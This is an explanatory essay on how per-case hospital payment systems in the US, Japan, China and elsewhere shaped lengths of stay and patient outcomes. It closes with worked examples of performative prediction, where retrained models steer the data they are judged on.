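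Recoding is easier for an auditor to catch than premature discharge. A second coder can read the medical chart and assign the DRG again, as Hsia and colleagues did, but nobody can observe how a discharged patient would have done with three more days in the hospital.

### Choosing patients

Patients in the same DRG differ in ways that a hospital can often see in advance. An 85-year-old who lives alone will usually take longer to discharge than a 66-year-old with a spouse at home, but the hospital is paid the same for both if they have the same diagnosis. A hospital that wanted more patients like the second could open a clinic in a younger neighborhood, decline transfers from nursing homes or close a service that attracts difficult cases, all without turning anyone away at the door.

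The evidence that hospitals admitted more patients is weaker than the evidence for their other responses, although payment per case could have encouraged them to do so, particularly for profitable diagnoses. Medicare discharges fell by 10.5% between 1983 and 1985, the first decline in the program's history. Dafny also found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients in the diagnoses whose prices rose most.

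Neither finding rules out selection within a DRG, where a hospital would prefer one pneumonia patient to another. This is hard to study with payment records because hospitals would select on characteristics that the DRG leaves out, such as whether the patient has a spouse at home. If the records included that information, the payer could adjust the price for it.

Japan accidentally gave some hospitals an incentive to select patients. It pays many hospitals by diagnosis group and raises a hospital's rates if a score shows that its patients need more resources than average. Until 2026 the score used resources per stay, so a long stay could make up for light daily care. In figures from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, patients with aspiration pneumonia, which develops when food or fluid gets into the lungs, stayed 18.6 days on average and needed less care per day than the average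 patient. They still raised the score more than one group of heart attack patients who had a procedure to open an artery and stayed 13.8 days. A hospital that treated only aspiration pneumonia would have scored 60% above average. The ministry has since changed the score to count only resources used early in the stay. Its figures don't show that any hospital chose patients to raise its score.

### Japan's daily rate and the average stay

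Unlike Medicare's system, Japan's pays for each day instead of each case. It began at 82 hospitals in 2003. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *令和８年度診療報酬改定 ５. 入院（DPC/PDPS）*, a guide to the 2026 payment rules, puts the number at 1,686 hospitals, with about 83% of the country's general acute-care beds. The daily rate for each diagnosis group falls in steps as the stay goes on. In the standard version, it first falls at the 25th percentile, the day by which a quarter of patients have left. It falls again at the end of "period II", which for most groups was the national average stay until 2026.

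Suppose a group has a 25th-percentile stay of 4 days and an average stay of 10, and care costs ¥30,000 a day on average. At illustrative rates, the hospital receives ¥36,000 for each of the first four days and ¥26,000 for each of the next six. The total for ten days is ¥300,000, which equals the average cost. From day 11 the rate drops by 15%, to ¥22,100.

By the second week, a patient often needs less care than at the start. If a patient costs the hospital ¥24,000 a day by then, it makes ¥2,000 by keeping him on day 10 and loses ¥1,900 by keeping him on day 11. Under Japan's rates, a hospital with empty beds therefore does best to keep him through day 10 and then send him home. If other patients are waiting, it may do better to discharge him sooner and collect the higher opening rate for someone else. Under Medicare's fixed price, the hospital would save money by discharging him on any earlier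 day.

A survey for the 2026 revision provides direct evidence that hospitals manage patients to this date. The ministry asked 1,761 hospitals about their clinical pathways, which are standard day-by-day plans for treating a condition. Of the 1,638 that used them, 1,028 said they set the planned length of stay mainly by the end of period II, a national statistic based on past stays. Only 425 relied mainly on their own average.

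Some hospitals also measure their performance by the share of patients who leave within period II. Min-Iren, a Japanese federation of medical institutions, calls period II an indicator that hospitals should aim for and publishes this share. Among the 33 hospitals that reported for 2024, the median was 60%, with a range of 44% to 73%. The federation notes that this is a management indicator and that each hospital's figure needs its own interpretation. *Current status and issues of the extended diagnosis procedure combination (DPC) hospitalization*, by the surgeons Otsuka and Iwagaki, examines stays beyond period II as a problem in its own right among patients with stomach and bowel cancer.

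If hospitals plan discharges around a date, more patients should leave on that day than on the days around it. An excess of outcomes at or just past a value that carries a reward or penalty is called bunching. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare found it among patients with spinal fractures who did not have surgery. Their discharges were relatively high at the end of period II and at the end of period I, when the rate first drops. The ministry's *DPC/PDPS 等作業グループからの最終報告について* (2025), the final report of a working group on the payment system, notes that several diagnosis groups had far more patients at particular lengths of stay. One opinion in the working group was that the system gives hospitals an incentive to keep patients until a certain day.

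In the United States, the worry was instead that patients would leave too soon. Besstremyannaya (2016) found signs that average stays moved in both directions at 1,068 Japanese hospitals between 2006 and 2012. Hospitals whose average stays had been in the shortest quarter before they changed payment systems lengthened them. Hospitals above the median shortened theirs, and those with the longest stays shortened them most. Unplanned readmissions also increased at the hospitals above the median. Part of this convergence can be chance, since a hospital with an unusually short average in one period will tend to be closer to the middle in the next. But it also fits a payment system that makes stays near the middle length the most profitable.

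A second cluster appeared when hospitals moved patients between wards. A patient can move from a ward covered by the daily rates to another ward in the same hospital and later return. If he returned within seven days with the same illness, the ministry counted both periods as one stay, so the high opening rate did not apply again. In data from April 2023 to March 2024, more patients returned on day 8 than on any other day. Discharges from American long-term care hospitals show a similar cluster at a payment threshold. The working group considered a longer waiting period but expected the peak to move to the new limit. Since June 2026 the ministry has generally counted both periods as one stay, however long the gap.

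The ministry did not find the same jump among patients who had left the hospital and were readmitted, perhaps because a hospital can move someone to another ward for a week much more easily than it can send them home and arrange for them to come back.

Japan also changed the end of period II in June 2026. In most diagnosis groups, a minority of long stays pulls the average above the median. For groups where stays vary relatively little, the date now follows the median instead of the average, though it can't move by more than 10%. If a group has an average of 20 days and a median of 17, period II now ends on day 18. A hospital whose pathway follows the national date will plan to discharge these patients two days earlier, even though the patients haven't changed.

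*Reducing Length of Hospital Stay Does Not Increase Readmission Rates*, a study of Japanese cancer surgery, explains that the ministry recalculates stays and costs every two years. Each new date will therefore partly reflect how hospitals responded to the previous one. Hospitals that plan around the same date also make stays more alike, which could bring more diagnosis groups under the stricter median rule. A separate efficiency score also pushes stays down by raising payments to hospitals that discharge patients sooner than others with the same mix of cases. A hospital that keeps patients for 10 days when similar patients would stay 12 elsewhere scores 1.2. All hospitals therefore have a reason to try to be faster than average, and the average falls as they do.

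### China's regional averages

China began testing DRGs in 30 cities in 2019 and soon added a second method, the diagnosis-intervention packet (DIP). Each packet combines a diagnosis and a treatment that appear together in local hospital records, and carries points that reflect its average cost in the region. The regional insurer divides a fixed budget among hospitals according to the points they earn. A national plan called for one of the two methods to cover all eligible hospitals by the end of 2025.

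Studies of the DIP reform differ on whether it shortened stays. Most use interrupted time series, which extends the pre-reform trend and checks whether the figures jump or change direction when the reform starts. *Evaluating the Effect of Diagnosis–Intervention Packet (DIP) Reform in China*, published in 2026, covers patients with chronic lung disease in one city. Their average stay fell by 0.58 days in the first month, and the monthly trend turned downward.

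Other results point the opposite way. In Guangzhou, stays were already falling by 0.08 days a month before the reform, and *The effects of the diagnosis-intervention packet payment reform in China* (2025) found that the decline slowed to about 0.02 days a month afterward. *Variations in the impact of the new case-based payment reform* (2023) found that stays immediately lengthened by 0.37 days. *How do inpatients' costs, length of stay, and quality of care vary* (2023) found that stays were falling steadily before the reform and that this trend did not change overall afterward. As in Switzerland, stays were often already getting shorter, so anyone who compared only the first and last years would have credited the reform with a decline that began before it.

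A citywide average can also hide what happens in one department. A hospital paid the regional average for each case may limit each department's budget to the average for its patients. If it deducts any overspending from the department's bonuses, the doctors face a quota that does not appear in the insurer's rules. A patient who has used up the average amount may then be told that the insurance has run out.

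China's National Healthcare Security Administration, which oversees public health insurance, responded to such complaints in 2024. It said it had never issued a rule limiting a single hospital stay to 15 days or anything similar. It objected to hospitals that treated the average payment as a ceiling and made patients leave, transfer or pay for themselves, and it invited patients to report them. The statement does not show how many hospitals imposed limits. Studies of citywide averages can't show this either, because the average could stay the same if one department discharged its longest-staying patients early while others kept theirs a little longer.

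## What happened to patients?

A hospital earns the same $12,000 for the pneumonia patient whether she goes home well or confused and short of breath, and its bill to Medicare may look the same. Researchers therefore had to read medical charts and check who was still alive months later to find out whether shorter stays harmed people. RAND, an American research organization, began a four-year study of this kind with the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1985. *A Summary of the Effects of DRG-Based Prospective Payment System on Quality* (Davies, Allen and colleagues, 1990) reprints the eight articles from that study.

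### Five conditions, before and after

Medicare moved hospitals across the country to prospective payment at about the same time, so the RAND team had no similar hospitals still on the old system to use for comparison. *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation* (Kahn, Keeler and colleagues, 1990) instead compared patients from 1981 and 1982, before the change, with patients from 1985 and 1986, after it. The nationally representative sample had 14,012 Medicare patients with heart failure, heart attack, pneumonia, stroke or hip fracture.

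Before comparing death rates, the RAND researchers had to adjust for how sick patients were when they arrived. Suppose a hospital treats 100 mild pneumonia cases, of whom 5 die, and 100 severe cases, of whom 25 die. Its death rate is 15%. If doctors start treating 40 of the mild cases at home, the hospital has 60 mild cases, of whom 3 die, and the same 100 severe cases. Its death rate rises to 17.5%, even though care has not become worse. Because hospitals had changed how they recorded diagnoses on their bills, the researchers took clinical details from the medical charts.

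The average stay fell by 24%, and the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%. The drop in hospital deaths overstates the improvement, because a patient who leaves sooner has fewer days in which to die there. A better test is to count deaths within a fixed period after admission, wherever they happen. Kahn and colleagues found that adjusted mortality fell from 16.5% to 15.4% at 30 days and from 29.6% to 29.0% at 180 days. They called the 180-day rate essentially unchanged.

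These results make a large increase in deaths very unlikely. They can't show on their own what would have happened without the reform, because hospital care was already improving before 1983. If better care alone would have lowered 30-day mortality to 14.9%, the new payment system could have raised it by half a percentage point and the rate would still have been 15.4%. In *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment System*, Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990) looked for such an effect by examining trends over time and comparing subgroups of patients and hospitals. They concluded that the payment system had not affected mortality.

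### Going home unstable

Patients' condition at discharge did get worse. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) reports that the share of patients who left hospital unstable rose by 3 percentage points, or 22%. That implies a rise from about 14% to about 17%. Among hip-fracture patients, instability usually meant new confusion or new incontinence. The number of patients who went home unstable, rather than to another facility, rose by 43%, and Rogers and colleagues attributed the greater risk of an unstable discharge home to the payment system. Within 90 days of leaving, 16% of unstable patients died, compared with 10% of stable ones.

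Average mortality did not rise even though more patients left hospital unstable. The increase in unstable discharges would add only about two deaths per 1,000 patients. Before the reform, about 140 of every 1,000 patients left unstable and 860 left stable. At the death rates above, about 22 and 86 of them would die within 90 days, or 108 in all. After the reform, about 170 left unstable and 830 left stable, which gives 27 and 83 deaths at the same rates, or 110 in all. Meanwhile, 30-day mortality fell from 16.5% to 15.4%, or 11 fewer deaths per 1,000, so better treatment in hospital could easily outweigh the harm from early discharge.

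Two extra deaths per 1,000 would also be hard to detect. With roughly 7,000 patients in each period, chance alone would typically make the two death rates differ by about five per 1,000. Across a million patients, though, two extra deaths per 1,000 would mean 2,000 more deaths.

This estimate assumes that instability caused the whole difference in death rates. Some unstable patients were probably sicker throughout and would have died even after a longer stay, so the true figure may be lower. But death rates leave out most of what can go wrong. A woman who goes home newly incontinent and lives is counted as a survivor, even if her family now has to look after her day and night. Draper and colleagues raised this possible burden on families and recommended that hospitals assess more systematically whether patients are ready to leave.

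### The hip-fracture dispute

The most alarming evidence came from a single hospital, where a 1988 study by Fitzgerald, Moore and Dittus found many more hip-fracture patients going on to nursing homes. The share of patients still in a nursing home a year later had risen from 9% to 33%. If that was typical, many people who would once have recovered and gone home were now staying in nursing homes permanently.

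Broader studies found no effect that large. Among RAND's patients who had been living at home, 4% more did not go straight home after the reform, and an additional 1% had prolonged nursing home stays. OTA's *Hip Fracture Outcomes in People Age 50 and Over*, a review of the evidence, cites data on 565 patients in two states. Of those who went to a nursing home in 1985 and 1986, only 17% were still there six months later. OTA estimated that, nationwide in 1990, 14% of hip-fracture patients were in a nursing home a year after leaving hospital.

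These figures conflict less directly than they seem to. Some studies counted all hip-fracture patients, while others counted only those who went to a nursing home. Nearly all patients who were living in a nursing home when they fell go back there, whatever the payment system, so a sample with many of them will show many long stays. Local services also differ greatly. A patient who can't yet walk safely may go home in a city with plenty of home nursing but stay in a nursing home in a city without it. OTA suggested that available funding may affect which services patients use more than their needs do. The 1988 study's results could therefore be accurate for its own hospital but unrepresentative of the rest of the country.

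What happened at discharge is less disputed. Most before-and-after studies found that more hip-fracture patients went to nursing homes under prospective payment. OTA also cites a study of more than 2,500 patients. Among those who went home, the share who were unstable rose from 9% before the reform to 17% afterward. Among those who went to a nursing home, it barely changed, from 26% to 27%, so a researcher who counted only nursing home residents would have missed the increase. OTA found no increase in deaths, in hospital or later.

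### Deaths that came sooner

Under prospective payment, all hospitals stopped receiving extra money for extra treatment, but the average price they were paid per patient fell at only some of them. Cutler (1995), in *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes under Prospective Payment*, compared the two groups, which the national before-and-after figures could not do. At hospitals whose average price fell, a greater share of deaths occurred in hospital or shortly after discharge. By one year after discharge, the extra mortality had disappeared.

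Suppose 30 out of 100 patients die within a year at each of two hospitals, but 14 of them die in the first month at the hospital whose price fell, compared with 10 at the other. The one-year death rates would show no difference, although four people had lost up to eleven months of life. Looking only at the first month, we might conclude that the price cut had killed four people who would otherwise have recovered, when they would have died within the year.

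This is compatible with RAND's finding that 30-day mortality fell nationally. Deaths could have fallen almost everywhere because of better care, but fallen less at hospitals that had lost money.

Cutler also found that readmissions increased once hospitals were no longer paid for each additional service. The patients do not seem to have been sicker, and Cutler attributed the increase to changes in hospitals' accounting. For example, a hospital paid by the case has a reason to record two admissions where it would once have recorded one long stay.

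### Three later reforms

In April 2009, Hong Kong's Hospital Authority began using DRGs to adjust the budgets of public hospitals, and in 2012 it went back to setting overall budgets without them. This gives researchers an unusual check, because any effect DRGs caused should have reversed when they were dropped. *Evaluation of Length of Stay, Care Volume, In-Hospital Mortality, and Emergency Readmission* (Wu, Fung and colleagues, 2022) covers 7.6 million hospital episodes among people aged 45 and over, spanning both changes.

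Switzerland made DRG payment national in 2012. In *Association of the Swiss Diagnosis-Related Group Reimbursement System With Length of Stay*, Kutz, Gut and colleagues (2019) examined 2.4 million hospitalizations of adult medical patients between 2009 and 2015 to test whether existing trends changed at the start of 2012.

South Korea introduced voluntary DRG payment in 2002 for seven groups of common procedures, including cataract surgery, appendix removal and cesarean delivery, and made it mandatory for smaller hospitals in July 2012 and for larger ones a year later. *Effects of a mandatory DRG payment system in South Korea* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) compared hospitals that had to switch with hospitals that had already volunteered. This method, called difference in differences, uses the change among the volunteers to estimate how the other hospitals would have changed without the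 mandate.

| Reform and study | Design | Stay | Readmission | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1983 (Kahn and colleagues; Draper and colleagues) | Before and after, adjusted for sickness | 24% shorter | Unchanged | 16.5% to 15.4% at 30 days; 29.6% to 29.0% at 180 days |
| Hong Kong, DRGs introduced in 2009 (Wu and colleagues) | Interrupted time series | 1.8% shorter at once | Emergency readmissions 2.4% lower at once | Hospital deaths 4.1% lower at once |
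| Hong Kong, DRGs withdrawn in 2012 (Wu and colleagues) | Interrupted time series | 0.9% longer at once | No immediate change | No immediate change |
| Switzerland, 2012 (Kutz and colleagues) | Interrupted time series | Same rate of decline as before | 13.8% in 2011, 15.0% in 2015 | Hospital deaths fell slightly faster |
| South Korea, 2012–13 (Choi and colleagues) | Difference in differences | About 1 day shorter at small hospitals and 0.8 at large ones, relative to volunteers | Lower | Not measured |

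In Hong Kong, stays became shorter when DRGs arrived and longer when they left, so the payment system probably affected them. But the effect was tiny, since 1.8% of the previous average stay of 3.8 days is about an hour and a half. Deaths and readmissions fell when DRGs arrived but did not immediately rise when they left, so Wu and colleagues think other quality programs introduced around the same time may have caused the improvements. Later deaths weaken the evidence for this somewhat. After DRGs ended, the monthly trend in hospital mortality worsened by 0.27%, which would cancel the original 4.1% drop in about 15 months.

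Swiss readmissions had been declining, but they rose when the new system began in 2012 and then leveled off at the higher rate. Shorter stays don't obviously explain the rise, because the average stay fell by about 0.2 days a year both before and after 2012. Among heart attack patients, readmissions rose from 12.8% in 2011 to 20.5% in 2012, while deaths in hospital rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. It is hard to see how care for one condition could have worsened that much in a single year. A change in how hospitals recorded cases, or divided treatment between visits, seems at least as likely. Kutz and colleagues had no data on deaths after discharge, which would have helped to show whether care got worse.

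South Korea has the best comparison group of the three, but also the patients least likely to come to harm. At small hospitals that had to switch, the average stay fell from 6.5 days to 5.3 in the first year, and readmissions fell from 1.9% to 0.7%. Both hardly changed at small hospitals that had volunteered. The volunteers were an imperfect match, since their average stay was already only 2.5 days and many of their patients had come for cataract surgery. Choi and colleagues adjusted for diagnosis and excluded cataract patients from the readmission figures. They warned that the results might not apply to diseases with more complications.

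### Why the results differ

What happened to patients depended partly on how long they stayed to begin with. American hip-fracture patients stayed more than 20 days on average before 1980, so a hospital could often send someone home several days sooner without much risk. A hospital in Hong Kong, with an average stay of under four days, had far less time to cut. The American results from the 1980s are therefore limited evidence about further reductions today. Taking five days off a three-week stay may be harmless, but that doesn't show that taking two more days off an already short stay is safe.

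The effect of a shorter stay also depends on the care patients get after discharge. If the pneumonia patient goes home on day 7 and a nurse visits every morning, she still gets most of the care she would have had during three more days in hospital. If nobody visits, she misses that care. Two hospitals that shorten stays by the same amount can therefore have quite different effects on patients.

The level of the price also matters. In Cutler's study, deaths came sooner where the average price had fallen. In South Korea, average medical costs per patient at the small hospitals that had to switch to DRG payments rose from $1,032 to $1,267 in the first year. Choi and colleagues note that these payments were higher than the fees they replaced. A hospital that receives more money for each case has less reason to economize on care.

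How hospitals respond also depends on the previous payment system. Hong Kong's hospitals had worked within fixed budgets, so linking those budgets to the number of cases encouraged them to treat more people. Monthly admissions rose by 2.9% when Hong Kong introduced DRGs. If the additional patients were less sick, they would have lowered the average stay and the death rate without any improvement in care. The researchers adjusted for age and other illnesses, but hospital records may not fully capture how sick patients were.

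The measured effect of a reform can also depend on how long researchers follow it. In China, *The Impact of DRG-Based Payment Reform on Inpatient Healthcare Utilization* (2025) found that hospital stays immediately fell by 0.8 days, but that the trend then turned upward by 0.05 days a month. At that rate, the initial reduction would disappear after 16 months. *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior* (Mahgoub, Aljaber and colleagues, 2026), a review of six studies published since 2010, reported that the effect in England grew over the years. German stays showed no systematic reduction.

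Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Deaths in hospital tend to fall when patients leave sooner, as the RAND figures showed, so the lower hospital mortality in Switzerland and Hong Kong is weak evidence that patients did better. Readmission rates depend on how hospitals record return visits and which patients they admit. In one Beijing study in the review, deaths and readmissions declined, but so did the share of surgical cases and the average complexity of patients' conditions, which suggests that hospitals may have chosen patients who were easier to treat. Mahgoub and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for length of stay and very low for readmission.

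### Patients who left much sooner than expected

All these studies compare averages for large groups. If only one patient in twenty is at risk from an early discharge, harm to those patients will barely change the average. Baker and colleagues looked more closely at individual stays among 83,445 Medicare patients who left hospital alive between 1991 and 1997 after a heart attack, heart failure, internal bleeding, chronic lung disease, pneumonia or a stroke.

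The researchers divided each patient's actual stay by the stay expected for a similar patient. A patient who stayed 4 days when the expected stay was 8 has a ratio of 0.5. They then sorted patients into ten groups by this ratio and compared deaths and readmissions across the groups, adjusting for risk. They also separated patients with a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to try to restart the heart if it stops. Doctors often write such an order for someone who is very frail or close to death.

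Most patients without an order did about as well at the end of the period as at the beginning, even though stays had become much shorter. Those who left far sooner than expected died no more often than expected. But among patients with an order written in the first two days, mortality after discharge rose by 21% to 72%, depending on the condition. In this group, patients with unusually short stays were also more likely to die than expected for their risk. Readmission rates stayed level except among heart failure patients, whose rate rose by 15%.

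Baker and colleagues suggested that faster discharge might explain some of the increase in deaths. Faster discharge can raise mortality after discharge without anyone dying sooner. Suppose that, out of 100 such patients, 10 die in hospital on day 8 and 90 leave alive, of whom 18 die in the following weeks. Mortality after discharge is 20%. If the hospital instead sends everyone home by day 7, those 10 patients die outside the hospital on day 8. Mortality after discharge is then 28%, a 40% increase, although every patient lived exactly as long as before. Mortality rates also don't show how patients died. Some would have been glad to die at home, but others may have made a last journey by ambulance and died without adequate pain relief.

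The reassuring result for everyone else is also limited, because physicians usually send patients home early when they are recovering quickly. We would expect these patients to do well, so we cannot infer from their low death rate what would happen to a slow-healing patient who had to leave on the same day. Patients with exceptionally long stays can also be missing from the figures. Newhouse and Byrne (1988) found signs that patients who needed more than 60 days in hospital had moved to hospitals exempt from the new payment system.

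The American and Swiss systems based payment on an average, but individual stays could still vary. The studies are fairly good evidence that average stays can fall a long way from a high starting point without a measurable rise in deaths. None of them tested a rule that every patient must leave by the average day. Such a rule would most affect the patients who could stay longer under these systems.

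## How does the feedback between a model and behavior work?

Suppose a payer made every patient leave by the average day of discharge and then recalculated the average from the resulting stays. Fairly simple mathematics shows where this rule could lead. Long before machine learning, economists asked whether a forecast can come true if people hear it and react, and the mathematics grew out of that question.

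### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and the change would make it wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that two replies appeared in 1954, a paper on prices by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and a paper on elections by Herbert Simon. They showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it.

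Suppose a forecast ŷ leads to an outcome *y* through a rule *R*, so that *y* = *R*(ŷ). The forecast comes true if it equals the outcome it produces, which means *y* = *R*(*y*). Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

For example, some voters like to back a winner, so a candidate's share of the vote might be 30% plus half the share the last poll predicted. If the poll predicts 50%, the candidate gets 55% and the poll is wrong. A prediction of 60% would be right, because 30% plus half of 60% is 60%.

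The general argument requires only that *R* has no jumps. A share of the vote must lie between 0% and 100%, so the outcome is at least as high as a forecast of 0% and at most as high as a forecast of 100%. Because *R* has no jumps, at least one forecast from 0% to 100% must equal the outcome it produces.

If behavior jumps when a prediction crosses some threshold, there may be no prediction that matches the behavior it causes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If forecasters put the chance of many infections above 50%, policy makers impose social distancing and there are few infections. Otherwise, policy makers do nothing and there are many. Every forecast is wrong, unless forecasters make separate forecasts for what will happen with and without distancing.

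The 1954 argument proves that a forecast can still be accurate after people react to it. It doesn't show how to find such a forecast, and there may be several. It also doesn't show that anyone would want the outcome.

### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended this idea to machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person and rarely fits everyone perfectly. They write θ (theta) for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. For simplicity, θ in the examples below is a single predicted stay in days, the same for every patient.

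The distribution map, *D*(θ), gives the distribution of data that will arise if an organization deploys the model θ. If an insurer manages patients to a predicted stay of 17 days, *D*(17) is the distribution of stays it will then record. *D*(25) may be quite different, but the insurer can only observe it by using a prediction of 25 days.

A loss, ℓ(*z*; θ), measures how wrong the model is about a case *z*. A common choice is the squared error, so a prediction that is 3 days off has a loss of 9. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

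PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from *D*(θ).

Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the cases they are compared with. So calling a model the best one available can mean two different things.

- A model θ_PS is *performatively stable* if no other θ has a lower average loss on data drawn from *D*(θ_PS). Retraining on those data gives the same model back.
- A model θ_PO is *performatively optimal* if no other θ has a lower PR(θ), when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

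An organization can check stability by refitting the model on the records it already has and seeing whether the model changes. To check optimality, it would have to know what would have happened under models it never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable forecast can differ from the forecast with the lowest performative risk. As an illustration, suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.1 × (*p* − 0.5), where *p* is the published forecast. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. Exaggerating a little makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.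 This change in the coin accounts for all of the tiny reduction in average squared error, from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

### When retraining settles down

When the data change, organizations usually retrain. They deploy a model, collect the data it produces, fit the best model for those data, and deploy that one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

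ε < γ/β.

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. The size of the shift is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the cases to turn one set of data into the other.
- β (beta) limits how strongly the loss responds to the data. If a case changes by one unit, the slope of the loss curve changes by at most β.
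- γ (gamma) is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its lowest point. With a large γ, the curve is like a steep-sided bowl, and even a slightly worse model has a clearly higher loss.

The proof follows the difference between two models through one round of retraining. Suppose the models differ by one unit. The data they produce then differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss curve by at most εβ. The curve has curvature of at least γ, so its lowest points for the two datasets, which are the retrained models, are at most εβ/γ apart. If εβ/γ is less than 1, every retraining brings the models closer together. If it is 0.5, for example, ten retrainings shrink the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold.

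When the influence is weak, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues showed that the distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the most the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. Retraining then brings the error close to the lowest possible, even if no one has worked out how people respond.

### Staff who aim for the prediction

Suppose patients need 20 days in a nursing home on average, with a standard deviation of 8 days, and the model predicts the average for everyone. Case managers move each stay a fraction *a* of the way from the patient's need to the model's prediction, θ. They also cut *d* days, perhaps because their manager praises them for stays shorter than predicted. A patient who needs *n* days therefore stays (1 − *a*)*n* + *a*θ − *d* days.

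Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.2 days, or about five hours. If the model predicts 20 days, the average stay is 19.8, so the retrained model predicts 19.8. The next predictions are 19.64 and 19.51, and they eventually settle at 19. In general, the stable prediction is 20 − *d*/(1 − *a*), and the standard deviation of the recorded stays shrinks to (1 − *a*) × 8.

| Pull toward the prediction, *a* | Stable prediction (days) | Standard deviation of stays (days) | Stay of a patient who needs 36 days |
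|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 8 | 35.8 |
| 0.5 | 19.6 | 4 | 27.6 |
| 0.8 | 19 | 1.6 | 22.2 |
| 0.95 | 16 | 0.4 | 16.8 |
| 1 | None; falls by 0.2 at each retraining | 0 | Same as everyone else's |

Staff cut the same five hours in every row. When the pull is weak, the average stay falls by roughly that much. When the pull is strong, each cut lowers the next prediction, staff undercut that prediction too, and the total reduction grows to four days. If *a* is 0.95 and the insurer retrains once a year, the prediction takes about 14 years to get halfway from 20 days to 16. Annual reports would show stays shortening by a fifth of a day or less each year, which could easily be mistaken for steady improvement in efficiency.

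The shrinking spread is also misleading. At *a* = 0.95 almost everyone leaves within a day of day 16, so in the records patients seem to hardly differ and the model seems to predict their stays extremely well. Patients who need less care also move toward the average, so someone who needs 10 days stays 15.5. An insurer would have no reason to extend that stay, but a hospital paid by the day might, as Japan's figures suggest.

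In this example, *a* equals ε, because raising the prediction by one day lengthens every stay by *a* days and so shifts the data by exactly *a*. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) points out that β and γ are both 2 for the squared error, so the theorem's condition becomes *a* < 1. The five hours affect where retraining settles, but not whether it does.

At *a* = 1, recorded stays no longer depend on what patients need. Every patient stays 0.2 days less than predicted, so each round of retraining lowers the prediction by 0.2 days. After 50 rounds, it has fallen from 20 days to 10. In practice something would stop the fall, such as a doctor refusing to sign a discharge. But the model's error wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would stay under five hours.

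The size of *a* depends mostly on power. It may be close to 0 if a family hears a prediction and can ignore it, but close to 1 if an insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the family can't pay on their own. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, the most a firm can shift people's data, on average, by changing its algorithm.

### When the prediction is a ceiling

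An insurer that wants to save money has a reason to shorten long stays but not to lengthen short ones. Suppose three patients need 10, 20 and 30 days, and the insurer stops paying on the predicted day. The first prediction is the average, 20 days. The patient who needs 10 days leaves on day 10, and the other two leave on day 20. The average stay is now 16.7 days, which becomes the prediction for three new patients with the same needs.

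| Round | Prediction | Stays | Average error | Needed days not provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10, 20, 20 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 10, 16.7, 16.7 | 2.2 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 10, 14.4, 14.4 | 1.5 | 21.1 |
| 4 | 13.0 | 10, 13.0, 13.0 | 1.0 | 24.1 |
| Limit | 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 30 |

The average falls toward the shortest stay, because the ceiling removes the long stays that would have balanced the short one. In the limit, the forecast is correct for every patient, but two of the three get less care than they need, and one of them gets 20 days less.

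A prediction of 10 is stable, but so is every lower number. If somebody enters 6 by mistake, all three patients leave on day 6, and retraining gives 6 again. Retraining would correct such a mistake in an ordinary forecast, but here the mistake changes the stays used for retraining. The theorem doesn't rule this out because its condition fails when the ceiling is below 10. Moving the ceiling by one day then moves every stay by one day, so ε is 1.

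Medicare's average lengths of stay soon stopped falling in the 1980s, unlike the averages in these examples. Hospitals could offset a slow-healing patient's long stay with other patients' shorter ones, so the averages probably influenced individual stays much less than these examples assume.

### Learning and steering

The fall in error comes from both learning and steering, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate with an identity. Let φ (phi) be the model now in use and θ the one that will replace it. The new model's performative risk is its loss on the current data, *D*(φ), plus the change in its loss when the data move from *D*(φ) to *D*(θ). Learning reduces the first term, and steering reduces the second.

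When the ceiling moves from 20 days to 16.7, the prediction's error falls in two steps. On the existing stays of 10, 20 and 20 days, the old prediction has an average squared error of 33.3 and the new one 22.2. This drop of 11.1 is learning, because 16.7 describes those stays better. Once the insurer enforces the new ceiling, the stays become 10, 16.7 and 16.7 days, and the error falls to 14.8. This further drop of 7.4 is steering. Even the learning is suspect, because one of the 20-day stays would have lasted 30 days without the first ceiling.

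Steering isn't always bad. A school that predicts which students will drop out wants to change the outcome.

Perdomo shows that harmful steering is possible even if predictions are required to be *calibrated*, meaning that events with a forecast of 70% happen 70% of the time. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is exactly right, but one that switches at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number is right on average and can pass essentially any test of calibration. It is also useless, since it gives almost no information about whether the event will happen, and its squared error of 0.25 is about the highest that any forecast has in this example. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, for an error of 0.01.

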